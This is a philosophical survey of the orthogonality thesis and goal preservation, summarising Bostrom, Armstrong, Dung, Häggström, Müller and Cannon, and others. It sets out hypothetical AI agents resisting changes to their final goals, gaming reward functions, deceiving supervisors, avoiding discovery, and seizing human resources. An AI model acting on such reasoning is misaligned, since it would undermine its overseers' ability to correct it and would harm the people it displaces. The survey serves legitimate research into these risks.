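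Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is possible. In a footnote, he warns that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. He suggests predicting a particular machine's goals from its designers' intentions and competence. A machine that began as a detailed copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

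He does claim that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This seemed natural in 2012, when one might imagine a programmer writing the goal down. It is less obvious for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

If the thesis is true only as a claim about which minds are possible, it still refutes the idea that a superintelligence must be good, but it does not show that we should expect a bad one.

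### If Hume is wrong about motivation

One objection is that a superintelligence would discover what is good and that this discovery would move it to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the claim that the discovery alone would move it. As Bostrom presents Hume's view, beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire, even when they are beliefs about what it would be good to do.

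Suppose two people read about a famine and both believe that a donation would feed a child, but only one donates. On Hume's view, the belief shows both of them how to help, and only a desire for children to eat explains why one of them does. The other may also believe that donating would be good and still not donate, if he has no desire to do what is good. A paperclip maximiser could likewise hold every true belief about ethics and have no motive to act on any of them.

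This supports the orthogonality thesis, but many philosophers think Hume was wrong, and Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume's view. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

Even if moral beliefs motivate an agent, its other desires might be stronger. A heroin addict may believe that he ought to keep a promise to his daughter, and the belief may give him some motivation to keep it, but his craving is stronger. A machine's moral beliefs might likewise influence it somewhat without ever outweighing its desire for paperclips. To rule this out, an opponent of Hume would have to show that moral beliefs motivate strongly enough to outweigh any competing desire, which is a much bolder claim than that they motivate at all.

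Alternatively, a highly intelligent agent might lack the motivating beliefs. This seems less convincing for a superintelligence, which would presumably surpass us at ethical reasoning too. But Bostrom adds that fully grasping moral facts might require a further faculty, which an otherwise brilliant planner could lack. For example, if fully understanding why cruelty is wrong requires the ability to suffer, a machine that feels nothing might write excellent essays about cruelty and still lack the motivating belief.

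Bostrom's third suggestion is that some systems might be too alien to have anything we could call beliefs or desires. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky counted as an optimisation process, produces eyes and wings without believing or wanting anything. A theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to a powerful system of this kind. However, Bostrom has to add that someone could build such a system to pursue any goal, which is close to what he is trying to establish.

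This shows that refuting the thesis requires more than refuting Hume, though it doesn't tell us how likely such minds are.

### Armstrong's first step: minds that could exist

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, sets these disputes aside and asks which goals we could put into an AI. He points out that nobody expects a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

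He begins by admitting that the orthogonality thesis is false if we take it literally, because an agent might want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. His remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He does not try to show that a mind could move freely from one combination of goal and intelligence to another.

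His first step is to show that such agents are possible in theory, and for this he uses AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives. It starts with every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could express, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. As it observes more, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that fit. At each moment, it takes the action that leads to the highest expected reward, given all the hypotheses and their weights. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights environments in the same way, so we can describe AIXI as the agent with the highest possible score on that measure:

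$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is a policy, a rule that selects an action based on everything the agent has seen so far, and μ ranges over all computable environments. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment μ, and V is the policy's expected total reward there. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. "Arg max" means that AIXI is the policy with the greatest weighted total. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, but computer scientists have described computable agents that approximate it.

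The goal affects only V. If we reward the agent for cured patients instead of paperclips, its methods of learning and planning stay the same. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true in this extreme case.

Strictly speaking, AIXI maximises reward, so a sufficiently clever agent might seize control of the reward signal instead of making paperclips. Armstrong sets aside such difficulties about measuring a goal. His other idealised agent is less vulnerable to this problem. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics, can calculate the results of any action, and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. The same forecasts would be useful whether that agent's goal was to make paperclips or cure patients.

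To get from these impossible agents to physical ones, Armstrong imagines one of them designing the best machine that could run in our world and pursue its goal. If the designer could succeed, such a machine can exist, even though the designer cannot. Anyone who denies this must hold that for some goal G, no efficient algorithm could pursue G. If so, a human society could not design one in a million years, even if some powerful being promised great rewards for success and destruction for failure. Nor could a wealthy and determined society effectively pursue G itself. Armstrong thinks this last consequence conflicts with everything we know about human nature, since people would surely make paperclips very efficiently if they had a strong enough reason.

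The thought experiment about the designer comes close to assuming its conclusion, since someone who doubts that the machine is possible will also doubt that the designer would succeed. The example of a human society is more persuasive because organisations full of intelligent people have pursued trivial and terrible aims. Together, these arguments make a strong case that intelligent agents with bad goals are possible.

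### Armstrong's second step: human-level AI

Even if such agents could exist, we might be unable to build them. Armstrong next argues that if people can build AI as capable as a human, they can build it with a very wide range of goals.

This is easy to show for some designs. If the AI has a separate utility function that its programmers wrote, they could write a different one. But neural networks and people do not contain a separate list of goals, so Armstrong looks for arguments that would also cover such systems.

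He begins with the variety of human goals, pointing to saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who enjoyed watching public executions. He argues that if we can build an AI at all, we could presumably build one with any goal that a person has had, for example by making a digital copy of that person's brain.

People also pursue a far wider range of instrumental goals than final ones. Someone held at gunpoint might file papers, solve equations or put sharks into tanks, and would use all their intelligence to do it properly. Armstrong proposes building the roles of gunman and victim into one machine. A simple component measures progress towards G and punishes a capable component when progress is poor. The machine as a whole then pursues G, even if the simple component understands little. He also offers a gentler version based on companies, whose employees do many things for money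 that they would never pursue as final goals.

Whether G is the final goal of such a machine depends on what a final goal is. Armstrong says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that standard, a machine that always ends up making ice cream has ice cream among its goals, even if its capable component makes it only out of fear. The standard is reasonable for predicting what a machine will do, but less satisfactory for learning what a mind cares about, since a frightened clerk in a murderous bureaucracy may care only about his salary. The arrangement may also be unstable, because a component much cleverer than whatever threatens it will look for a way to end the threat.

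### Armstrong's third step: superintelligence

Armstrong agrees that the thesis is most vulnerable here. We would probably create a superintelligence through a process such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, which might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two views that oppose the thesis. According to incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we made could have. According to convergence, every superintelligence we made would end up with one of a small set of goals.

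Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who had goal G would try to prevent it. For example, a criminal gang that built a superintelligence and suspected that such machines tend to become moral would program it not to care about morality and watch for any change. If convergence is true, these efforts must fail every time. Armstrong also suspects that the idea gets its appeal from the word "rational". It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but absurd that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

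That question proves little. A chess program does not know that anyone is hungry, so it cannot show how a mind with general understanding would behave.

The oracle argument is better because it concerns general understanding. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including the likely results of different decisions. If we could build one, we could attach it to an AI of merely human ability with goal G. This AI would ask the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then do whatever best served G. Together they would form a superintelligent system with goal G. One might object that a real superintelligence would refuse to answer when it saw what the answers were for. Armstrong replies that every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. It would be strange if only agents with certain goals could have this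 ability, and if they lost it whenever those goals changed.

He also considers a superintelligence supervised by a large committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to G. This might work for a moderately superintelligent machine, but he accepts that it fails if the machine is clever enough to deceive or seduce any such committee.

Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that we could build, not to have proved it. His weaker conclusion is that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. His arguments against convergence seem strong if designers can influence a machine's goals at all. They are weaker against incompleteness, since agents might be unable to have some kinds of goal even though they could have many others. They also do not show which goals are likely. As Armstrong says, a specific team will build the first such machines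 with specific aims in mind, so for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not give a machine good goals.

### Dung's argument from reinforcement learning

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung looks at how developers already train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to take well-rewarded actions more often. A reward function sets the reward for each result. In the standard version, the developers specify this function from outside, and the system learns to earn as much reward as it can.

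Dung argues that reinforcement learning resembles the orthogonality thesis. The reward function corresponds to the final goal, and skill at earning reward corresponds to intelligence. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including a very simple one such as the score in a video game. Sometimes they choose the function badly, and systems playing video games have found ways to collect points without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. Greater skill at earning reward would presumably help such a system collect points faster, but it would not make the system play the game properly.

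This argument goes further than a thought experiment because it concerns a method that developers use, including on commercial language models after their initial training. It gives some support to the claim that people could build a superintelligence with bad goals. But Dung concedes that nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce a superintelligence's ability to solve many kinds of complex real-world problems. A system that earns reward only from one video game has little reason to learn medicine or law. If general ability requires particular kinds of reward, it constrains goals to some extent. Even for narrower skills, a system has nothing to learn from if rewards are too rare.

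Dung is also unsure how far his argument extends to other kinds of training. The final goal of a system trained without rewards is harder to identify, and some philosophers deny that systems trained only on correct examples can have goals.

A further difficulty is that a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Dung uses a thin notion of a goal, on which a system has a goal if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour. Suppose that developers reward a system for reaching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a game level. The system may learn simply to go right, in which case it will run past the coin if someone moves it. Its goal would then be to go right, not to reach the coin. This makes it harder to build a machine with a goal of one's choice, but it gives no reason to expect that the accidental goal will be a moral one.

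The argument is least useful for predicting which goals AI systems are likely to have. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and most want products that are helpful and do not harm their customers. Evidence from current models can partly show how well training achieves this.

### Whether cooperation pays

Someone could accept all this and still expect a superintelligence to treat us well because kindness is often useful, which was part of More's case for benevolence. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three routes by which intelligence might lead to better conduct: an agent might be kind because kindness serves its other goals, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each route is insufficient or unlikely for a highly intelligent AI unless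 its designers deliberately prepare for it.

The direct appeal to self-interest can work while people have enough power. Suppose people offer the strong paperclip planner 20 extra paperclips for carrying out plan C, which brings the total to 25. If they discover it carrying out plan B, they confiscate 95 of its 100 paperclips. If the probability of discovery is *p*, plan B yields 100 − 95*p* paperclips on average. When *p* is 0.9, that average is 14.5, so the machine chooses plan C and people benefit greatly. But if *p* falls below about 0.79, plan B again yields more paperclips on average. A more intelligent machine would probably be better at avoiding discovery, so its reason to be kind could disappear as its abilities grew.

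Joshua Fox, in *Benevolence*, an article for the Less Wrong wiki, argues that benevolence is useful to an AI only while humans have roughly as much power as it does. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, note that much work on machine ethics takes human superiority for granted. Without that superiority, they argue, machines would have to want the same outcomes as humanity as ends in themselves.

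Economists reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, a principle called comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it frees her to operate. But the principle compares trading with leaving the other party alone, and a superintelligence would also have the option of taking the other party's resources. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 paperclips a day to the machine, while the land and energy that keep him alive would yield 5 if the machine took them. The machine would gain more by trading with him than by ignoring him, but it would gain the most by taking his land and energy. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the machine might replace us with a better trading partner.

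The economic historian Gregory Clark notes that 3.25 million horses were at work in Britain in 1901, ploughing fields and pulling wagons. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread, there were fewer than two million. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law would protect us where trade did not. Younger people could join together and take the savings of the retired, but they don't, and machines might similarly let humanity retire with its property. This seems most plausible if many machines of similar power need property law to deal with one another, and less so if one machine dominates the rest. Younger people also have reasons for restraint that machines may lack, since they expect to grow old and many of them love someone who already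 has. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even law-abiding machines could persuade us to make bad bargains until we had nothing left.

Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, agrees that designers should not rely on benevolence to emerge, but he thinks Fox dismisses the possibility too quickly. In response to a talk in which Fox used our treatment of horses as an example, Cannon points to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. This is a fair point about people, but campaigners do not usually expect animals to repay them. The movement is therefore evidence that some people value animal welfare for its own sake, which is a different route to benevolence from expecting something in return. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* gives a less flattering explanation, that people have extended moral concern to others mainly where the benefits outweighed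 the drawbacks.

Cannon also doubts that a machine with a simple goal could last. He says it could hardly go on winning at chess or making money if it destroyed the circumstances that make chess and money possible. That may protect us from a machine whose goal requires human opponents or customers, but making paperclips requires neither.

A lasting disposition to be benevolent would be more reliable than case-by-case calculation. An agent may benefit from becoming trustworthy if others can see its motives, because they will then make agreements with it that they would not make with a known opportunist. Bostrom suggests that an agent might therefore make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. Doing so could improve conduct among machines that need one another's trust, but it would help us only if the machine needed our trust too and we could tell a sincere machine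 from one that was pretending.

The remaining route to better values is the one transhumanists most hope is real. Fox notes that people who at first cooperate for their own advantage sometimes come to value the good of others for its own sake, a change that Kant described. Fox thinks a powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way, because an agent that replaces its final goals will usually achieve less of what it wanted before. But the same is true of people, and some of them change anyway.

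## Whether a rational agent would question its own final goals

If people can give up their most important goals, a much more intelligent agent could presumably reconsider its final goals too. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, might realize that this goal is not worth pursuing.

### An ambiguity in the case for existential risk

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this thought against the standard argument that AI puts humanity's survival at risk. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, a blunter form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If both are true, a superintelligence might have a goal incompatible with our survival, and we could not stop it.

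Müller and Cannon think the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which covers every cognitive ability people have. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. If so, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises do not show that a machine with the general intelligence to escape our control could also have any goal.

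Müller and Cannon think that using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises does not save the argument. If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would be capable enough to threaten humanity's existence. If both concern general intelligence, the machine could also think about whether its goal was worth pursuing, so its intelligence could not be combined with just any goal. They accept that an instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they do not attribute that danger to superintelligence.

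Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear such machines readily imagine it working out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The same people do not imagine it working out that killing all humans has negative utility, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a mind able to think of robbing a bank to win at Go should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

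They see four ways to defend the standard argument. Its supporters could say that the machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, that it could reflect on them but would not, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the revision.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers all four in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since people can. He rules out that it would revise a goal without acting on the new one, because AI researchers use "goal" for whatever the system acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to do so more than other animals, which might suggest that more intelligent minds would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation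 and suspects that the answer depends on the machine's design. His main claim is that reflection would rarely or never lead it to change those goals.

He also denies that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, and a machine with far more of it than we have could get out of our control. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he is inclined to treat all intelligence as instrumental.

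Häggström answers the claim that the Go machine cannot have certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a statement and concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any statement that we can. But it would be less likely than we are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence also helps a mind avoid false beliefs. Whether it would conclude that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, because the utility is then exactly zero. If it means a decrease in pleasure minus suffering in the world, the machine may well agree, but Häggström expects that it would not care.

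Häggström's reply is stronger on the second reading. Müller and Cannon are presumably talking about what is bad in general, so defining it in terms of Go does not address their claim, but Häggström does not need that definition. A machine could reason expertly about ethics while caring only about Go, like the mathematician who writes a treatise on the good life and goes back to the lawn. It would have general intelligence and an arbitrary goal, and both premises could be true of it.

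Müller and Cannon might answer that a machine with such a good understanding of ethics would come to care about it, and Häggström does not claim to settle this. He allows that there may be moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, in which case most of his reasoning fails. He is sceptical but gives this some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe of this kind over the next hundred years at around 10 percent. Müller and Cannon accept that moral truth could favour our extinction, so we might not be safe even if an AI obeyed it.

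### Why an agent would usually keep its goals

Häggström expects so little revision because an agent needs a standard for comparing its present goal with a possible new one, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the present goal. Bostrom calls the resulting tendency goal-content integrity, and other writers call it goal preservation.

Suppose an agent's only final goal, G, is that a million paperclips exist by the end of the decade. It considers replacing G with H, the goal of saving a certain forest. If it keeps G, it will work on paperclips, and G has a 0.9 chance of being achieved. If it replaces G, somebody else might still make the paperclips, but the chance falls to 0.1.

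| Choice | Chance that G is achieved | Chance that H is achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep G | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Replace G with H | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose achieving G has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0. The expected utility of keeping G is then 0.9, and that of replacing it is 0.1, so the agent keeps G. It can read the right-hand column and knows that an agent with goal H would make the opposite choice, but its own utility function gives no weight to the forest.

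Bostrom considers preserving an agent's goals more fundamental, in a sense, than its survival. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to avoid deletion if a copy with the same goal carries on. A program that survives with a different goal may do nothing for its former goal, or may even work against it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that someone turns into a minimiser.

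Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent whose basic desires are picked at random would, according to decision theory, be biased towards preserving them. This agrees with Bostrom, although Gallow is sceptical about some of the other tendencies Bostrom predicts. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that such predictions need an account of what promoting a goal is, and doubts that the existing accounts support them. The example above assumes that an agent promotes G by making G more probable.

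The example also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, as Tarsney assumes of the agents he studies. They rank the situations they could move into by the utility they could expect there if they kept maximising the same utility function. He calls this a substantive assumption, and he is not convinced by arguments that every highly optimised agent must fit it. If some intelligent minds work differently, the arithmetic may not describe them.

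### When a goal recommends its own replacement

Even an agent that fits the assumption will sometimes change its goals. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

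The new goal happens to be attractive, but the calculation would have been the same if the captor had demanded loyalty to thumbtacks. Häggström notes that the example may also fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a recent and controversial approach. Part of the motivation for the theory is that an agent might protect itself from blackmail by being the kind that does not give in.

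Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals:

- Others can see its goals, and a different goal would make a better impression. This includes the trustworthy agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal.
- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and it has reason to satisfy or frustrate them. Häggström's ultimatum is an extreme case.
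- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth. A long clause about paperclips inside volcanoes might never affect a decision, so the agent could delete it.

Bostrom mentions two further complications. An agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into new terms, just as someone who wanted to please the river gods would have to work out what to want after learning hydrology. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose might also adopt the goal of helping them, because doing so would be evidence that they will adopt the goal of helping it. He adds that it could get the same benefit by acting as if it had that goal.

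In all four listed cases, the agent's reason to change its final goals comes from something it already wants. The compassion case is the most hopeful for anyone who expects reflection to improve a mind, but it requires an agent that already wants to be compassionate.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that an agent can drop a final goal without being instrumentally irrational. They call instrumental rationality "means-rationality" and contrast it with "ends-rationality", which is close to substantive rationality. Obviously, an ends-rational agent might drop a goal after finding reasons against it. But people who predict that agents will preserve their goals usually rely on means-rationality alone, which Southan, Ward and Semler think cannot support the prediction.

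A simplified version of one of their examples illustrates their argument. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but does not press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and does not paint on the second, when she no longer has it. If means-rationality requires only that agents take the means to the goals they have, Marian seems to meet that requirement on both days.

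The natural reply, which Southan and his co-authors call the delay objection, is that she broke it when she decided not to press the button. They accept that it is normally irrational to give up means one will need later, as Marian would by throwing away her brushes. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time the wall is left unpainted for good, she no longer aims to make it blue, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

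One critic, in the Less Wrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, answers that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. Marian might press the button, paint carefully and still fail because of a flood, and nobody would call her irrational. An agent is irrational when it neglects a necessary means while it has the goal. On the first day Marian wants a blue wall and knows she must press the button to get it, so she errs that day, just as she would if she threw away the brushes.

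The expected-utility rule applies when she chooses. If a blue wall has a utility of 1, pressing the button gives her a good chance of that utility, while not pressing it gives her 0. The critic seems right about a deliberate choice of this kind.

Southan and his co-authors have a better case if Marian simply stops caring about the wall. On what philosophers call a wide-scope view, means-rationality forbids only having an end while not taking the means to it. A man who intends to run a marathon but never trains can satisfy the rule by training or by giving up the marathon, and nothing in the rule favours training. In a related dispute about human action in general, the philosopher Matthias Haase objects that Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of instrumental rationality makes it irrational to abandon all one's particular ends.

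Another question is whether having a goal gives anyone a reason to pursue it. Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* discusses the idea that a murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. If he has no reason to pursue the goal, he presumably has no reason to protect it either. But this concerns what he ought to do, and he may still pursue the goal.

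For predicting behaviour, it matters more how an agent evaluates the future. A participant in the same discussion contrasts two rules. An agent might choose the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_{0}(s_t)\right] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the world at time *t*, V<sub>0</sub> is the agent's values when it chooses, and V<sub>t</sub> is the values it will have at time *t*. Under the rule on the left, Marian judges the second day by what she wants on the first, so she presses the button. Under the rule on the right, she judges it by whatever she will want by then. That rule does not preserve goals, but it has an odd result. She would do best to start wanting something very easy, such as for the wall to stay exactly as it is.

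An agent that looks only one step ahead would have no basis for choosing between two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, even if one of them also changes its goal to making cakes. But such an agent would be poor at anything that takes planning, so a superintelligence is unlikely to be one. Southan denies that the argument assumes either the right-hand rule or short-sightedness. He says it concerns what instrumental rationality permits, not what any agent will do.

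The argument therefore threatens only the stronger claim that any agent, however alien, would be making an instrumental mistake if it dropped a final goal. Southan agrees that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely, so he does not dispute the figures of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that judges the future by its present goal will still tend to protect that goal. Southan calls the paper's target narrow and finds it plausible that AI systems will preserve their goals for other reasons, for example because we build them to be like us in this way.

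Even if the argument from the timing problem succeeds completely, it would give little reason to hope that intelligence improves values, because if a machine can give up its goal of making paperclips without being irrational, another machine can give up kindness without being irrational either.

### How people revise their aims

People change their aims, but they are not clear counterexamples to goal preservation, because it is often hard to tell whether a final goal has changed. Suppose a lawyer retrains as a nurse. She may always have wanted to be useful and decided that nursing was a better way to do it. She may have thought she wanted money and discovered that she had never cared much about it. Or she may have loved winning cases for its own sake and no longer does. Only in the last case has she lost a final goal. If she would go back to law on learning that it helped more people, being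 useful was probably her deeper aim, although people are not very reliable at predicting what they would do.

One could explain any apparent change in an agent's final goal by positing a deeper goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had the simple goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more basic measure, and then to pursue that.

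One could redescribe any change of heart in this way. One could say that the nurse's real goal was to practise law until she felt otherwise, and that the ex-gambler's was to gamble until he met his wife. If we always allow such redescriptions, no evidence could show that a final goal had changed, and the claim that final goals are stable becomes empty. Häggström later concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal of the simple kind.

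Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that the decision may still serve values the person already has. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which will also change what they value. People may also give up some goals because their goals conflict. But even if the old values explain the decision, the love that follows is no longer a means to them, since a parent who had a child for the sake of the role would not usually exchange that child for one who suited the role better.

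Many other changes in people's goals involve no decision. People lose interest in things, or come to care about different things after making new friends or losing someone close to them. According to the argument for goal preservation, an agent has a reason to prevent such changes if it foresees them and can do something about them. People often don't foresee them, and when they do, they seldom have a simple way to prevent them.

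Häggström thinks our flexibility may be a sign of confusion. We have no clear view of our final goals, if we even have any, so we try out one purpose after another until something suits us, and other people can easily influence the result. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, has a clear final goal. He suggests that the human who comes closest to its dedication is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin.

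This is surely true of some people, but a person who knows what she wants can still have reason to change, because she wants more than one thing. Suppose the agent in the table also cared about the forest, and valued saving it *w* times as much as making the million paperclips. Keeping G would score 0.9 + 0.2*w*, and replacing it would score 0.1 + 0.8*w*, so replacing G would be better if *w* were greater than about 1.33. An agent with several final goals can therefore use ordinary instrumental reasoning to decide to give up one of them. A woman who loves both her work and her children might give up an ambition in this way without being confused. The pure paperclip maximiser has no second goal, and making it more intelligent would not give it one.

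Southan suggests that a superintelligence may also differ from people in having no well-being. People's lives can go better or worse for them, so a person has a reason to give up a goal that is making her miserable, and she may be mistaken about her own interests if she abandons one that is making her happy. A superintelligence without well-being would have no such reasons to keep or abandon a goal.

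### Being able to reflect and wanting to change

Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals at least as well as we can. But the human cases suggest that this ability alone is not enough to change people. The nurse wanted to be useful, the ambitious mother loved her children, and the miserable person wanted relief. Reflection showed them what to do about motives they already had. Southan agrees that a pure egoist might want to remain one even if moral realism is true.

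Designers could give a machine a motive to revise its aims. A machine with the goal that Häggström described to Lindenfors, for example, would look for something worthier than paperclips and pursue that instead if it found it. The result would depend on the measure of worth that the designers chose, which might be our own idealised values. A machine with a bad measure would also question its aims, but it could adopt terrible new ones.

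Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis also holds for minds that revise themselves, almost any goal could be an endpoint. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey the same moral truth, there is only one endpoint. There might also be no endpoints, in which case a mind's goals would keep changing forever, or a moderate number, in which case the one a mind reached would depend on its initial goals. In that last case, a superintelligence could revise its goals a great deal, and its designers would have to give it initial goals close enough to a good endpoint for its reflection to lead there.

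## Whether intelligence depends on having certain values

The debate about reflection treats a mind's goals as separate from its skill at pursuing them. If a mind needed particular goals to become intelligent at all, its goals and its intelligence could not vary independently. Dung thinks an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires specific final goals.

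An argument that intelligence depends on having certain values might show only that an intelligent mind must value something, or it might show that the mind must value what is good. It might also show that minds usually pick up the values of whatever they learned from. That would be a fact about where minds come from, and a mind that learned from something else could have different values.

### Railton on how children learn

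In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton proposes a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations. If both abilities share a root, removing one would seriously damage the other. He contrasts this with building a general intelligence first and adding ethics later, in which case someone could presumably remove the ethics and leave the machine just as clever.

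Much of Railton's evidence comes from infants. A baby has to rely on her eyes and ears before she has any evidence that they are reliable, because any such evidence would reach her through them. Similarly, if she refused to rely on anyone who had not yet proved trustworthy, she would miss the experiences that could show her whom to trust. So she starts by trusting, and experience makes her more selective. Railton thinks she also starts out cooperative. In their second year, infants will try to help a stranger finish a task he has failed at, without encouragement or promise of a reward. Toddlers who succeed at a shared task tend to share what they gain from it.

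Learning to predict other people also gives a child skills that ethics requires. By nine months, infants can infer a person's goal from their actions. Later they understand that other people may want and believe different things from themselves. To predict that an adult will look for a toy in the wrong place, a child has to represent what the adult believes and set aside what she herself knows. She also has to set aside her own point of view to judge whether an action hurts someone else. By age three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an authority's rule if they see it as unfair or unduly harmful, so they are not just repeating what adults have told them.

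Railton looks for the same connection in adults, using informal polls of his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, five workers will die unless you beckon to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60 and 70 percent say that you should not beckon. In another, you can save the five by waving them off the track, but a bystander will respond to the wave by stepping onto the track, and he will die. Between 70 and 90 percent say that you should wave. In both cases, your gesture leads one person to his death. But most of the students would trust a roommate less after learning that he had beckoned, while learning that he had waved usually made no difference. Railton suggests that they judge the act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. If so, moral judgment uses the general understanding of people that we need for ordinary life.

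Railton also thinks that much of what we call individual intelligence is social. Two-year-old children are reportedly about as good at solving problems as chimpanzees of the same age. But two-year-olds can work with others on a task where each has a role and then share the reward, which even adult chimpanzees do not do spontaneously. He thinks this kind of cooperation gave rise to the languages and shared knowledge that later put humans so far ahead.

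### Dung's reply

Dung accepts that intelligence and skill at moral reasoning are connected, but replies that the orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, and that understanding morality does not entail caring about it. He also points out that Railton never claims that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Railton's hypothesis suggests that a system would acquire moral abilities by default as it became intelligent, which is compatible with Bostrom's thesis as stated, though perhaps not with its spirit.

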